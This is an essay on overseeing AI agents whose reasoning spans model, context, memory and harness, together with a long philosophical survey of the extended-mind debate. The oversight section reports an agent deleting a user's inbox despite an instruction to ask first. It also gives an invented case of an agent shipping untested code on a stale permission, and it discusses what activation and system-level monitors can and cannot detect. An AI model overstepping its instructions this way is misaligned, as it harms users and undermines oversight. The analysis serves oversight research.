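# Overseeing AI agents whose reasoning is spread across model, memory and tools

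## The parts of an AI agent and where its reasoning takes place

An AI agent is a language model run in a loop that lets it take actions, see the results and continue. The model takes in text and produces text. Ordinary software around it can turn some of that text into commands that edit files, search the web, send email or save notes for later. An agent sometimes works this way for hours without a person stepping in. Overseeing an agent means finding out why it acts as it does and stopping it when it acts badly. This is harder than overseeing a chatbot because much of what determines an agent's next action is stored outside the model, in saved notes, files and the results of earlier commands.

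When an agent has acted wrongly, its overseers have to decide which part to examine. Boman (2026) observes in *Localising Errors in Language Model Inference* that people often blame "the model" as a whole. This can lead them to examine the wrong part. In March and April 2026, users of Claude Code, a programming agent made by the AI company Anthropic, complained that it had become forgetful and less intelligent. According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, the cause was three separate changes to the product around the model, and the service that runs the model was unaffected. Engineers had lowered the default amount of reasoning the model does. They had also added an instruction that capped the length of its replies, and a later test linked the new wording to a 3% drop on one evaluation. The third change introduced a bug. The software was meant to delete old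 reasoning once from any session left idle for more than an hour, but it deleted reasoning on every later turn as well, so the model kept editing code without a record of why it had made its earlier edits. Human reviewers and several layers of automated tests missed the bug, and the engineers needed more than a week to find it. None of the three changes altered the model's learned numbers, so searching those numbers would not have revealed the cause.

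### The parts

A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training. They stay fixed while the model is in use, so everyone who picks Claude Opus 4.7 in Claude Code gets the same weights. Activations are the temporary internal values the model computes from a particular input. If Claude Code opens a file with a mistake in it and then opens the corrected version, the same weights produce different activations.

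The context is all the text the model receives at one step. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) lists what the context contains in Codex, OpenAI's programming agent: general instructions, definitions of the available tools, a description of which folders the agent may write to, the project's own instructions, the user's request, and everything that has happened since. Every model has a context window, which is the most context it can take at once.

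Chain of thought is reasoning text the model writes before it answers or acts, and then reads back as context. In Codex, OpenAI's servers return this text as a readable summary and an encrypted item. The user's computer sends the encrypted item back with the next request, and only the server can decrypt it. A scratchpad is working text or files that an agent keeps during one task, such as the plan that the model in Codex can update through a special tool.

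A memory store keeps records outside the model from one session to the next. Claude Code has one for each project, a folder of plain text files that the model writes for itself, with an index called MEMORY.md. Retrieval means selecting items from a store and placing them in the context. Anthropic's *How Claude remembers your project* explains that Claude Code loads the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of the index at the start of every session, and that the model opens the detailed files only when it needs them. A note can therefore stay in the store for months without affecting what the model does.

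Tools are programs the model can call. The agent in *Agents' Last Exam* (2026) can read and write files, run shell commands, search the web, operate a desktop and start other agents to work under it. Some of an agent's reasoning, loosely speaking, happens in its tools. For example, when an agent writes and runs a short program to add up a column of figures, the addition happens outside the neural network.

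The harness is the ordinary software around the model that assembles its input, runs its tool calls and saves its notes. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) summarizes the arrangement as "Agentic LLM = LLM + Harness", where LLM stands for large language model. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) defines a harness as a system for managing context, which aims to give the model everything useful at each step and nothing irrelevant or misleading. According to *Natural-Language Agent Harnesses* (2026), the harness also controls which tools the model may call, how the agent recovers from failures and when it may stop.

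### The loop

Write θ for the weights, c(t) for the context at step t and M(t) for the contents of the memory store. One turn of the loop is then:

a(t) = f(θ, c(t))

M(t+1) = U(M(t), a(t), r(t))

c(t+1) = B(c(t), a(t), r(t), R(M(t+1)))

Here a(t) is everything the model writes at that step, usually a chain of thought followed by a request to use a tool or a final message. The harness carries out the request and gets back a result, r(t). It updates the store by some rule U, which on most steps leaves the store as it was. Then it builds the next context, B, from the old context, the action, the result and R(M(t+1)), which is whatever it or the model has retrieved from the store. (Models usually pick words partly at random, so strictly f gives a probability for each possible output.)

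The weights θ have no time index t because nothing in the loop changes them, and changing them requires training the model again. Activations do not appear because the model computes them afresh from θ and c(t). Providers store some activations temporarily to save time, but the stored values depend only on text the model has already processed. Likewise, Codex sends the full conversation with each request, so it does not rely on the server to keep a record of earlier requests.

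| Part | Does it change while the agent works? | Does it last beyond the session? |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | No | Yes |
| Activations | With every word the model reads or writes | No |
| Context | At every step | Only in a saved transcript |
| Chain of thought | As the model writes it | Only in a saved transcript |
| Scratchpad | Whenever the agent edits it | Sometimes, as leftover files |
| Memory store | Whenever the agent, a person or a clean-up job writes to it | Yes |
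| Tools and harness | Seldom, though some outside services can change their list of tools mid-session | Yes |

In Codex, B normally just adds new text at the end. But once the conversation passes a set length, the harness replaces the history with something shorter, a step called compaction. Early versions of Codex used a written summary. The current one uses a list that includes an encrypted item which, in Bolin's words, "preserves the model's latent understanding of the original conversation". Someone with a complete log of what the harness sent and received would have that item but be unable to read it.

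### Why written steps add computing power

A model that writes out its steps can solve problems that it cannot solve when it answers immediately. This is because a transformer, the usual kind of language model, produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time and passes its input through a fixed number of layers for each token. Each layer takes the previous layer's output as its input, so the number of layers limits how many dependent operations the model can perform in sequence before producing a token.

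Suppose someone lists several thousand swaps among five cups and asks a model which cup hides the ball at the end. The ball's position after each swap depends on its position before. If the model answers immediately, it has to compute the result in a fixed number of layers, however long the list is. It can instead write down the ball's position after every swap, so that each step requires only the last written position and the next swap. Each token the model writes becomes input for the next, so the text serves as working memory.

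According to *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024), a network's depth limits how many serial computations the model can perform without writing intermediate steps, and writing T steps raises that number to T. In experiments on tasks thought to be inherently serial, models without a chain of thought either needed enormous depth or failed. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, showed that a chain whose length grows in proportion to the input lets a transformer recognise every regular language, a class of patterns that includes the cup problem, while much shorter chains add little. Both theoretical results rest on standard conjectures in complexity theory.

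These results also concern what a network could compute, and a trained model might use its written steps differently or hardly at all. *Chain-of-Thought Tokens are Computer Program Variables* (2025) offers some direct evidence that models store values in those steps. In two artificial tasks, the tokens held intermediate results and worked much like variables in a program. The model had only 1.5 billion weights, and it is unclear how far the finding carries over to the large models of 2026.

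Boman adds the correction that later steps depend on the tokens in the context, and that the characters on a user's screen are only a rendering of them. This matters for oversight because a Codex user sees a summary of the reasoning, while the model continues from the full version. The Claude Code bug was a failure of the context, which serves as the model's working memory. The weights were sound and the model reasoned at each turn, but the harness kept discarding what the model had written.

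### How much of the work lies outside the model

In *Externalization in LLM Agents*, Zhou, Chai and colleagues (2026) review how agent design has moved outward from the model's weights over several years. Developers first tried to put every ability into the weights, then learned to get more from the same weights by choosing the context well, and more recently have put their effort into the harness. One practical reason is that to correct a single fact in the weights, a developer has to retrain or edit the model and risks damaging something else, whereas anyone can correct a line in a file.

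The review's main idea comes from the cognitive scientist Donald Norman. A shopping list replaces the hard task of recalling items with the easier one of recognising them, without enlarging the shopper's memory. Similarly, a stored note lets a model apply a project's conventions from a line in its context instead of producing them from its weights. Zhou and colleagues extend the idea to "skills", written procedures for recurring jobs, and to protocols, which fix the format of exchanges with tools and other agents. They conclude that the model is "no longer the sole location of intelligence", but leave aside the philosophical question of whether outside notes can be part of a mind.

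The evidence for the review's stronger claim, that many of the largest gains in reliability have come from outside the model, is harder to judge. Zhou and colleagues themselves call their account of why skills help primarily theoretical. *Learning to Remember* (2026), a survey of memory techniques, points out that when an agent improves after getting a new memory system, the cause may be better access to its tools. Work also moves back into the model. According to *Spec-Driven Development for Agentic Software Engineering* (2026), harnesses tend to get simpler as models improve, and developers now put leading models through the last stage of training with particular harnesses attached, so the weights are already fitted to the software around them.

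*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) assigns all reasoning to the model and leaves execution, memory and record-keeping to the harness. This is a mostly accurate description of where each inference is computed, but it is a poor guide to finding faults, because a model can reason only from the premises in its context and the harness strongly influences what those premises are.

### A fault spread over three sessions

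In an invented example, an agent maintains an online shop's ordering software. On Tuesday, a developer tells it that a supplier's test server is down for repairs and that it may skip the tests for that supplier's part of the code until the end of the week. The agent saves the note "OK to skip supplier tests until Friday." On Thursday night, a clean-up job in the memory store shortens the note to "OK to skip supplier tests." The following Monday, in a new session, the agent changes the code that converts the supplier's prices. It retrieves the note, skips the tests and ships the change. The change contains an error that the tests would have caught, so the shop sells goods at the wrong price.

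No single step looks wrong. Tuesday's note was accurate. Thursday's summary dropped two words, but the shorter line was still true that day. On Monday the model followed a permission that it had good reason to take as genuine, and its chain of thought would show a sensible agent obeying the project's rules. The model's weights were the same on all three days. In Zhou and colleagues' terms, the note became stale and also over-abstracted, meaning that it lost a detail the later decision needed.

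AI agents in 2026 can already have their memory rewritten by a model. Anthropic offers a process it calls dreaming, in which a model reads a memory store and up to 100 past sessions and writes a new store. According to Anthropic's *Dreams*, the model merges duplicates and replaces outdated entries. The original store remains unchanged, so a person can compare the two, but according to Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents*, customers can also have memory updated automatically with no one checking. Dates on memory files are of limited help in catching errors. Claude Code can stamp a memory file with the time it was last written, but if a rewrite on Thursday dropped a deadline from a note, the note would carry Thursday's date and look newer than the accurate version it replaced.

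Something close to the invented case has happened. Goldman (2026), in *AI agents that do your work while you sleep sound great*, reported that an agent running on the OpenClaw software had deleted the inbox of Summer Yue, who works on AI safety at Meta, despite her instruction to ask for confirmation first. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) records that she had to stop the agent at the machine itself. The set-up had worked for weeks on a small test inbox. Yue, quoted in Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*, said that the real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, and "it lost my original instruction". She was not certain of this, because she had earlier deleted instructions telling the agent to be proactive and thought she might have missed one.

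Boman proposes testing such suspicions by changing one part, running the rest again and seeing whether the errors go away. If E is the average error rate before the change and E′ the rate after it, the system is sensitive to that change when Δ = E − E′ differs from zero. For the online shop, an investigator could run Monday's session a hundred times with the shortened note and a hundred times with "until Friday" put back. If the agent skipped the tests in 90 runs with the short note and in 5 with the full one, Δ would be 0.85, which would show that the missing words mattered.

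Boman warns that a positive result does not identify a unique root cause. In the example, a harness that ran the tests before every release, whatever the model decided, would also have prevented the fault, and a model more cautious about permissions with no end date might have too. More than one part can therefore be at fault, and the most useful one for an overseer to identify is often the one that is easiest to fix.

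### Weight analysis and activation monitoring

People who propose to settle such cases by "looking at the weights" may mean weight analysis, the study of the learned numbers themselves apart from any live task, or activation monitoring, the reading of the model's internal values while it works. Boman's scheme for dividing up a language model puts the weights in a fixed specification of the model and the activations in a work state that changes as the model runs. The two methods are used to answer different questions, though many research projects use both, and together they are commonly called model interpretability.

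Weight analysis would give the same result for the shop's agent on Tuesday, Thursday and Monday, assuming the same model did all the work. At best it could reveal a lasting tendency, such as trusting undated notes. Activation monitoring would give a different result each day, and on Monday it might detect something missing from the chain of thought, such as signs that the model had represented the risk of shipping untested code.

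It could not recover the missing deadline. A second shop could have the same agent, the same code and the identical line in its store, but a developer who really had given permanent permission to skip the tests. If Monday's context is the same in both shops, the activations are too, because they depend only on θ and c(t). A monitor inside the model therefore could not tell which shop's permission had expired. The difference lies in the history of the note, and finding it takes system-level monitoring, which tracks what passes between model, stores, tools and other agents across steps and sessions. Part of that history already exists for Anthropic's hosted agents. Anthropic's *Using agent memory* describes a permanent version of every change to a memory, and its *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents* describes a log of which agent and session each memory came from.

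## The extended mind debate: when a notebook counts as part of a mind

Zhou and colleagues leave open whether outside notes can be part of a mind. Clark and Chalmers (1998) argued in *The Extended Mind* that some can, and philosophers have debated the question since, mostly using people and paper as examples. Both sides accept that writing things down helps people remember and calculate. They disagree about whether the paper is ever part of the mind or always a tool that the mind uses.

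Clark and Chalmers apply their thesis to information processing and beliefs, and they allow that conscious experience may depend on the brain alone. According to Sprevak's *Extended Cognition* (2019), the thesis has inspired similar claims about experience, emotions and moods but does not include them.

### From Tetris to Otto

In the computer game Tetris, players turn falling shapes to fit the gaps below. They can imagine the turn or press a button that turns the shape on the screen. The cognitive scientists David Kirsh and Paul Maglio calculated that a quarter turn on the screen takes about 100 milliseconds, plus about 200 to select the button, while imagining the same turn takes about 1,000. They also found that players often press the button to learn whether a shape will fit. Kirsh and Maglio call this an epistemic action, one that changes the world to make a mental task easier.

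Clark and Chalmers then imagine a future player whose brain implant rotates shapes as fast as the computer does. They expect readers to count the implant's work as part of the player's thinking. The button sets off the same sort of computation, and the only obvious difference is that it happens outside the skull. The dispute is about whether that difference matters, so nobody can assume that it does.

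From this they draw a general rule, which later writers named the parity principle. If part of the world plays a role in some task, and we would unhesitatingly call the same process cognitive "were it done in the head", then that part of the world is part of the cognitive process. Under this rule, being outside the head is not a reason to deny that something is part of a cognitive process. The rule doesn't specify which processes inside the head are cognitive, and much of the later argument is about that gap.

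Clark and Chalmers's best-known example is about belief. Inga hears of an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art in New York, remembers that the museum is on 53rd Street and walks there. She believed the museum was on 53rd Street before she recalled it, just as people believe thousands of things they are not thinking about. Philosophers call such a belief dispositional, because having it means being ready to use the information when needed. Otto has Alzheimer's disease and writes whatever he learns in a notebook he carries everywhere. He hears of the same exhibition, looks up the address and walks to 53rd Street. Clark and Chalmers conclude that Otto also believed the museum was on 53rd Street before he looked it up, and that the notebook entry was part of that belief.

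A more cautious description is that Otto believes only that the address is in the notebook and learns the street by reading it. Clark and Chalmers object that this adds a step about the notebook to the explanation of nearly everything Otto does. They consider this as pointless as explaining Inga's walk by her beliefs about her own memory.

Clark and Chalmers also describe Twin Otto, who is physically identical to Otto from the skin inwards but once wrote 51st Street in his notebook by mistake, and so walks there. Hilary Putnam and Tyler Burge had already argued that what a person's thoughts are about depends partly on surroundings and history, but the twins in their examples behave identically. Otto and Twin Otto go to different streets because their notebooks affect what they do now, which is why Clark and Chalmers call their position active externalism. A critic can answer that the two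 brains differ once each man has read his page, and that this difference is enough to explain why they walk to different streets. The example therefore persuades only people who already think the men had beliefs about the address before reading it.

Clark and Chalmers consider several other possible differences between Otto and Inga. A thief could take Otto's notebook, but a surgeon could also tamper with Inga's brain. Otto can't consult his notebook in the shower, but Inga can't consult her memory while she is asleep either. Otto's access is slower, but someone with a poor link to her own biological memory would still have beliefs if she could retrieve them without a struggle. Otto also has to read the address, whereas Inga just recalls it. Clark and Chalmers reply that if Otto and the notebook form one system, reading is a transfer within that system, and calling it perception of something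 outside begs the question. This reply defends the thesis against the objection but gives a doubter no new reason to accept the thesis.

### The conditions on the notebook

Clark and Chalmers do not count every notebook as part of its owner's mind. They pick out four features of Otto's case:

- Regular use: where the notebook might help, Otto seldom acts without consulting it.
- Easy access: he can get at the information without difficulty.
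- Automatic endorsement: he accepts what he reads without checking it.
- Past endorsement: he consciously accepted the information at some earlier time, and it is in the notebook because he did.

A guidebook that a tourist looks at once lacks the feature of regular use. For most people, the Internet probably lacks several of the features, though Clark and Chalmers were writing in 1998 and made an exception for anyone unusually reliant on computers. They saw no reason in principle why one member of a very interdependent couple could not store some of the other's beliefs. The features come in degrees, and some cases will have no definite answer.

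Clark and Chalmers themselves call past endorsement "arguable". People may acquire beliefs from things they never consciously noticed. If someone planted an address in Inga's memory, she might well count as believing it, even though she never accepted it. Requiring past endorsement for beliefs stored in a notebook but not for those stored in a brain would break the parity principle.

The past-endorsement condition also makes belief depend on history. Suppose a stranger adds a false address to the notebook in a perfect imitation of Otto's handwriting. Otto will find it, trust it and act on it as he does with his own entries, so the only reason not to call it his belief is that he never endorsed it. Clark and Chalmers raise the question of a tampered notebook but decline to give a general answer. In a footnote, they consider removing history from the account or keeping it in a minor role. Clark's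 later list of conditions leaves out past endorsement.

Rupert (2004), in *Challenges to the Hypothesis of Extended Cognition*, argues that supporters of the thesis face a problem whether they keep or drop the condition. Without it, anyone with a telephone believes the correct number of every person in the directory, because the directory service is always available and easy to reach, and callers accept what the operator tells them. It would be absurd to say that Otto already knows the number of a stranger he has never heard of. The fact that people act all day without phoning the operator doesn't rule the service out, because regular use requires only that they consult it when it is relevant, and someone who needs an unfamiliar number usually does.

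If supporters keep the condition, a person turns an entry into a belief by consciously accepting it, and that acceptance takes place inside the person. Rupert grants that this is consistent with the thesis, which requires only that some parts of cognition lie outside. But the person inside the skin then has an authority that the notebook lacks, so it is more natural to say that he uses the notebook than that it is part of his mind.

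### Coupling, constitution and the mark of the cognitive

Fred Adams and Ken Aizawa think that no list of such conditions could be enough to make a notebook part of a mind. Their paper *Defending the Bounds of Cognition* opens with a joke at Clark's expense: Why did the pencil think that 2 + 2 = 4? Because it was coupled to the mathematician. Two things are coupled in this sense when they interact closely and reliably. They accuse Clark of inferring that a notebook is part of a thinker's cognition from the fact that it is coupled to the thinker, and they call this the coupling-constitution fallacy. A nerve is coupled to the muscle it makes contract, but its release of chemical signals is not part of the contraction. In the same way, Otto's trust in his notebook may show only that his mind depends on the notebook.

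They argue that whether a process is cognitive depends on the nature of the process, which calls for a "mark of the cognitive", an account of what makes a process cognitive. They propose, in part, that cognition must involve at least some non-derived content. The word "dog" has derived content because it gets its meaning from a convention among English speakers, whereas a thought about a dog does not get its meaning that way. A community can agree that a yellow flag will mean surrender, but it cannot decide by agreement what the firing of a set of neurons will mean. This is also their answer to the Tetris example, because the shapes on the screen are the blocks the player turns, not representations of them.

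Adams and Aizawa add that cognition consists of particular kinds of causal process, which psychologists have begun to describe in laws. One is Weber's law, under which the smallest change a person can notice grows in proportion to the size of the original stimulus. There are similar laws for how people form and recall memories. Adams and Aizawa claim that processes of this kind occur in brains and that none currently crosses the skull, though they allow that this could change. Tools can be made of anything and work on any principle, and Adams and Aizawa doubt that string, a rock and a DVD player have enough in common for any science to cover them together with the brain.

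The weak point in Adams and Aizawa's case against the notebook is their mark of the cognitive. They admit that psychology has no well-established theory of what makes a process cognitive, so this standard is still a proposal.

*Coupling, Constitution, and the Cognitive Kind*, Clark's reply to Adams and Aizawa, uses a joke of the same form: the neuron thought there was a spiral pattern because it was coupled to the monkey. No single neuron in a monkey's visual cortex thinks, yet each is part of a system that does, so a pencil's inability to think doesn't show that it can never be part of a thinking system. Clark says that he and Chalmers were asking what kind of coupling makes an object part of a cognitive system instead of something the system uses, and that their conditions on the notebook were the answer. He says they never claimed that coupling makes an object cognitive in itself. He adds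 that people who believe in a mark of the cognitive need coupling too, because once they have found a suitable component, they still have to say whose mind it belongs to, and it is hard to see what else could decide that.

Clark is willing to suppose that all cognition needs some non-derived content, but it does not follow that every part of a cognitive system must have such content at every moment. While Otto reads the address and acts on it, many states in his brain have non-derived content. To address the times when the notebook is shut, Clark imagines Martians whose biology lets them store images of pages they have seen and read them later. The images contain ordinary conventional writing, so their content is derived, but most people would call this store part of the Martians' memory even before the Martians read anything back. If derived content does not exclude these stored images,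 it should not exclude Otto's notebook either.

Clark also doubts that the processes inside the head are as uniform as his critics' argument requires. For example, the visual processes that produce conscious experience may work quite differently from those that guide the hand. Adams and Aizawa reply that the brain has a limited set of mechanisms, however varied, while the range of possible tools is unlimited.

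Clark's reply answers the charge of a simple fallacy, but it does not establish that Otto's notebook is part of his mind. For that, the conditions would have to separate parts of a mind from tools, and Rupert's telephone directory example suggests that they do this badly. A determined opponent could also reject the Martian example by saying that the Martians carry a small library in their heads.

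### The embedded view and the profile of human memory

Rupert's own position, the embedded view, keeps most of what Clark and Chalmers observed. It holds that cognition stays inside the organism but depends very heavily on outside aids, often in ways psychologists had not expected. Suppose a man wants to speak to his best friend, the only other person in the room. He could maintain a detailed inner picture of the room and search it for someone who matches his memory of her, but it is much easier to look for the one thing that moves. The layout of the room reduces the work his brain has to do, but we need not count the room as part of his mind.

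Rupert warns against inferring that something is part of cognition just because we cannot understand cognition without it. A historian has to know about the German economy of the 1920s to understand Germany's invasion of Poland, but that economy was not part of the invasion.

Since both views fit the everyday facts, Rupert asks which is more useful to psychologists, and he tests the idea of extended memory against their findings. In one kind of experiment, people learn pairs of names, such as John and Sally, until they can supply the second name when they hear the first. The experimenter then says that all the couples have divorced and remarried, so that John now goes with Mary. People learn the new pairs more slowly because the old ones interfere, an effect psychologists call negative transfer. Someone who writes both lists in a notepad copies the second as easily as the first, and when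 asked about John she looks at the current page.

Human memory also shows a generation effect. Samuel Bobrow and Gordon Bower gave some people sentences that linked pairs of words, such as "The cow chased the ball", and had others make up their own. Those who made up their own sentences remembered the pairs better. Rupert argues that if both groups had a notebook open during the test, they would look up the answers and do equally well. The generation effect is an example of memory working well, so a supporter of extended memory can't dismiss it as a breakdown, as they might dismiss negative transfer.

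A person following a long conversation also has to keep track of who has said what. Someone who did this by writing in a notebook and flipping back through it would bring the conversation to a halt.

Rupert did not run these experiments with notebooks but predicted the results from how notebooks work, and his predictions are hard to doubt. He concludes that memory and notebooks belong to different kinds. A supporter of the extended mind can propose a broader kind, "generic memory", that covers any stored information a person can access, but Rupert questions what it would explain. A man who lives in a library has access to everything in its books, but to predict how fast and how accurately he will answer a question, a psychologist needs to know whether he remembers the answer or has to look it up. Most of the explanation comes from the differences between the stores. Where the two views explain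 a case equally well, Rupert prefers the embedded view because it requires less change to existing theory.

This is a strong argument against treating notebooks as the same kind of thing as human memory. But Clark and Chalmers made the narrower claim that the entries in Otto's notebook guide his actions as dispositional beliefs do. That claim depends little on whether he would be slow to learn a second list of names.

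### Sprevak's dilemma

Suppose a Martian learned the second list of couples as easily as the first. If remembering requires negative transfer, this Martian remembers nothing, however well he can describe what he did last week. Most philosophers would find that hard to accept. Many of them hold some form of functionalism, the view that a state is a belief or a memory because of what it does, whatever it is made of. One attraction of functionalism is that it allows creatures with very different bodies to have minds.

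Mark Sprevak turned this into a dilemma, which *Extended cognition and the metaphysics of mind* (Drayson, 2010) quotes and examines. It depends on how detailed a description of the job a functionalist requires. A description that includes human reaction times and patterns of forgetting excludes Otto's notebook, but also any mind that works differently from ours. A coarser description allows that a Martian who stores information as ink marks inside his head has a memory, but then, by the parity principle, Otto's notebook entries count as memory too, even though they are outside his head.

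A description coarse enough to include Otto's notebook, as Clark and Chalmers want, also includes much more. If a Martian's inner memory worked like a library or the Internet and counted as cognitive, then by parity a person's use of a real library would be cognitive too. A Martian might also be born with a procedure for calculating dates in the Mayan calendar 5,000 years ahead, which he has never used and does not know about. If that procedure is part of the Martian's mind, then an unopened program on someone's computer that does the same thing is part of that person's mind. Sprevak considers this plainly false and takes it as evidence against functionalism. He concludes that one cannot take the moderate position of including Otto's notebook while excluding the unopened program.

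Sprevak argues that the program cannot be excluded for failing the tests of regular use, easy access and automatic endorsement, because many processes inside the head fail them too. People do not automatically endorse what they imagine, for instance, yet imagining is cognitive. Drayson answers that Clark and Chalmers offered these conditions as features of dispositional belief, not as a test for cognition in general, so imagination is irrelevant. She admits that supporters would then need suitable conditions for every other kind of mental state.

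Michael Wheeler has another answer to Sprevak's argument, which Drayson also reports. Functionalists ordinarily hold that a creature made of different stuff could have a mind like ours, but Wheeler argues that Sprevak needs the much stronger assumption that whatever goes on inside a Martian's head is cognitive. The objection seems right about the Mayan calendar, since an unused procedure doesn't obviously belong to anyone's mind. It is less effective against the Martian whose memory works like a library, because he would use that memory every day.

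*Functionalist Interrelations among Human Psychological States Inter Se, Ditto for Martians* offers a further reply, defining each kind of state partly by its relations to others. Human belief might require certain relations to consciousness or deliberate judgement, while Martians have their own states with their own relations. That would answer the unopened program objection to functionalism. It would give less support to the claim that Otto's notebook is part of his mind, since the records in a human notebook may lack the relations that human beliefs need.

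### Complementarity, scaffolding and degrees of integration

Some supporters of the extended mind have stopped arguing that notebooks do the same job as memory. Wheeler describes a first wave of theorists who rely on the parity principle and a second wave who reject it or play it down. Second-wave theorists hold that an outside resource can be part of a cognitive system because it does something the brain does poorly. Rowlands complains that critics have always misread the parity principle as a rule that outside processes count only if they resemble inside ones. On that reading, each difference that Rupert finds counts against the notebook, whereas second-wave theorists think such differences are often why people keep notebooks.

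Ink stays as it is for years, and its owner can copy it, rearrange it or give it to someone else, while human memory tends to blend and revise what it holds. John Sutton calls this complementarity. *Introduction* (Sutton, 2006) discusses aids to memory in the surrounding world, in other people and within the person. A memorized rhyme for the number of days in each month is an example of an aid within the person.

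Richard Menary emphasizes integration. *The Extended Mind* (Menary, 2010), a collection he edited and named after the 1998 paper, includes chapters by him and Sutton. Menary starts from skills such as long multiplication, which a person learns from others and which has rules about what to write and where. He treats the written and neural steps of a trained person working on paper as stages of a single calculation. In his view, the coupling objection instead imagines a complete thinker to whom someone then attaches a notebook.

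This defeats the argument from different profiles but makes the embedded view harder to refute. Rupert can agree that ink and memory complement each other, and that schooling reshapes the brain to work with paper, and still say that the paper is a tool. Wheeler considers it established that thinking depends heavily on the body and the environment. He says supporters still have to justify the step from that dependence to an extended mind, and he looks to functionalism for the justification.

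The philosopher Kim Sterelny thinks it is seldom worth counting an outside aid as part of a mind. People constantly alter their surroundings to make thinking easier, and pass on the results to their children. He calls these supports scaffolding and treats Otto's notebook as an extreme case. Human digestion depends on cooking, but he thinks it is not helpful to call a soup pot part of the digestive system. Sterelny also argues that other people can often get at outside records, and that some of them have reasons to deceive, so a sensible person checks much of what he reads. Clark and Chalmers treat automatic endorsement of a notebook's contents as a sign that the notebook belongs to a mind. If Sterelny is right, such endorsement is often a mistake.

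Richard Heersmink asks how closely a person and a resource are integrated, rather than whether the resource is inside or outside the mind. He looks at how much information passes between them and in which directions, how reliably the person can reach the resource, how long the relationship lasts and how far the person trusts the resource. He also considers how fluently the person uses it, how easily they understand its contents, how far they have tailored it to themselves and how far using it has changed them. Otto's notebook would rank high on nearly all of these. A tourist's street map is easy to understand, but nobody has tailored it to her and she will throw it away within days. The approach allows useful comparisons between cases that the older debate would have classified the same way, but it sets no threshold for how much integration makes a resource part of a mind.

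### Mutual manipulability

Biologists also have to decide which things are parts of a mechanism and which merely affect it. The philosopher of science Carl Craver proposed a test for this, known as mutual manipulability, and others have applied it to cognition outside the head. Smart (2022), in *Toward a Mechanistic Account of Extended Cognition*, belongs to the same effort to explain extended cognition through mechanisms. Let S be what the whole system does and X what one candidate component does. Then X is part of the mechanism for S if:

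(a) some intervention that changes X also changes S, and

(b) some intervention that changes S also changes X.

A heart valve passes Craver's test because jamming the valve makes the heart pump badly, and making the heart pump faster makes the valve open and close faster. Craver also requires that the part already belong to the system that performs the activity.

Otto's notebook passes the test in both directions. Let S be Otto finding his way to the museum, and let X be the notebook holding the address and supplying it when he looks. If an experimenter changes 53rd Street to 51st on the page, Otto will go to the wrong street, and if she tears out the page, he won't know where to go. In the other direction, if she asks him to go to the museum, he will take out the notebook and open it at the right page. If she tells him that the museum has moved, he will cross out the old address and write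 the new one.

The street sign on 53rd Street fails the test. If someone painted over it, Otto might miss his turn, but asking him to go to the museum does nothing to the sign. The test also gives the answer Adams and Aizawa want in their own example of a nerve and a muscle. Changing what the nerve releases will change the contraction, but an electrode can make the muscle contract without any release from the nerve. Under this test, then, being coupled to a process is not enough to make something part of it.

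If X is only the ink on the page, the notebook fails the test when Otto looks up the museum, because reading does not alter ink. The notebook passes if X includes being opened and read, or if Otto has something new to write. But a tourist's guidebook is also opened and read, and the directory service responds whenever somebody calls it, so they would pass too. To exclude them, a philosopher would have to add something like regular use, which would reopen the dispute over the conditions.

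Craver's requirement that X already lie within the system causes more trouble. Anatomy shows that the valve is inside the heart, but the test was supposed to find out whether the notebook is inside Otto's cognitive system. Critics of the test also point out that nobody can intervene on a whole without acting on some of its parts. The experimenter's request reaches Otto's ears and brain, and his brain then moves the hand that opens the notebook. An embedded theorist would describe this as a brain using a tool.

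Even if the notebook clearly passed the test, that would show only that it is part of the mechanism by which Otto finds museums. Adams and Aizawa could accept that and still say that only the part in his head is cognitive.

### What each side would accept as evidence

Clark and Chalmers say that to refute them, an opponent has to find a deep, relevant difference between Otto and Inga other than location. They would support their own view by citing explanations of behaviour that become simpler once the notebook counts as memory. Adams and Aizawa want a recognisably cognitive regularity that holds across brain and tool together, and they complain that Clark has not produced one. They don't think information processing in general is enough, because a DVD player also processes information.

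Rupert is willing to settle the question by experiment, with psychologists treating people and their tools as single systems and seeing whether the research is productive. An occasional success would not persuade him, since the embedded view could probably explain it as well. He would want the broader categories to explain a large share of what psychologists already know about memory. Second-wave theorists would look for other evidence, such as signs that years of working with a notation have changed both how a person's brain solves problems and how the person lays out the page.

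Sprevak (2009), in *Inference to the Hypothesis of Extended Cognition*, points out that advocates and critics both argue mostly from how well each view explains the findings of cognitive science. He doubts this can settle the debate, because a rival view can explain the same findings. An experiment could measure how often Otto gets lost without his notebook, whether he would notice a forged entry, and how long a wrong address would mislead him. Clark and Rupert could agree on every result and still disagree about whether the notebook was part of his mind.

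## Distributed cognition: studying the whole working system

The cognitive anthropologist Edwin Hutchins studied a whole working group, including its instruments and division of labour, as a single cognitive system. This approach, which became known as distributed cognition, lets researchers study how people think with tools without settling whether Otto's notebook is part of his mind.

*Cognition in the Wild* (Hutchins, 1995) traces the idea to a day in November 1980 on the navigation bridge of a US Navy ship. Hutchins had come aboard to study the engine crew, but the navigation team's work caught his attention when he visited the bridge. When he began studying navigation in earnest in 1984, he still meant to study how individuals think. After a first period at sea, he realised how much depended on the way the crew shared the work.

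Near land, the team had to plot the ship's position every few minutes. Blomberg's *Do socio-technical systems cognise?* summarises the routine. Two sailors each sighted a landmark through a telescopic device and read off its bearing, or direction. They reported the bearings by telephone to a third sailor, who wrote them in a log, and a fourth drew the two lines of sight on the chart. The ship was where the lines crossed. Each step was easy, but one person could not have done them all in the time available.

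Hutchins describes this as computation, by which he means passing information through a series of physical forms. The direction of a lighthouse becomes an angle on a scale, then a spoken number, a written number and a pencil line. He argues that a group doing such work has cognitive properties that nobody could predict from its members' properties alone, because they depend on how the group is organised. These properties do not always help. In his computer simulations, groups that communicated more did not always get better results.

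### The landing speeds

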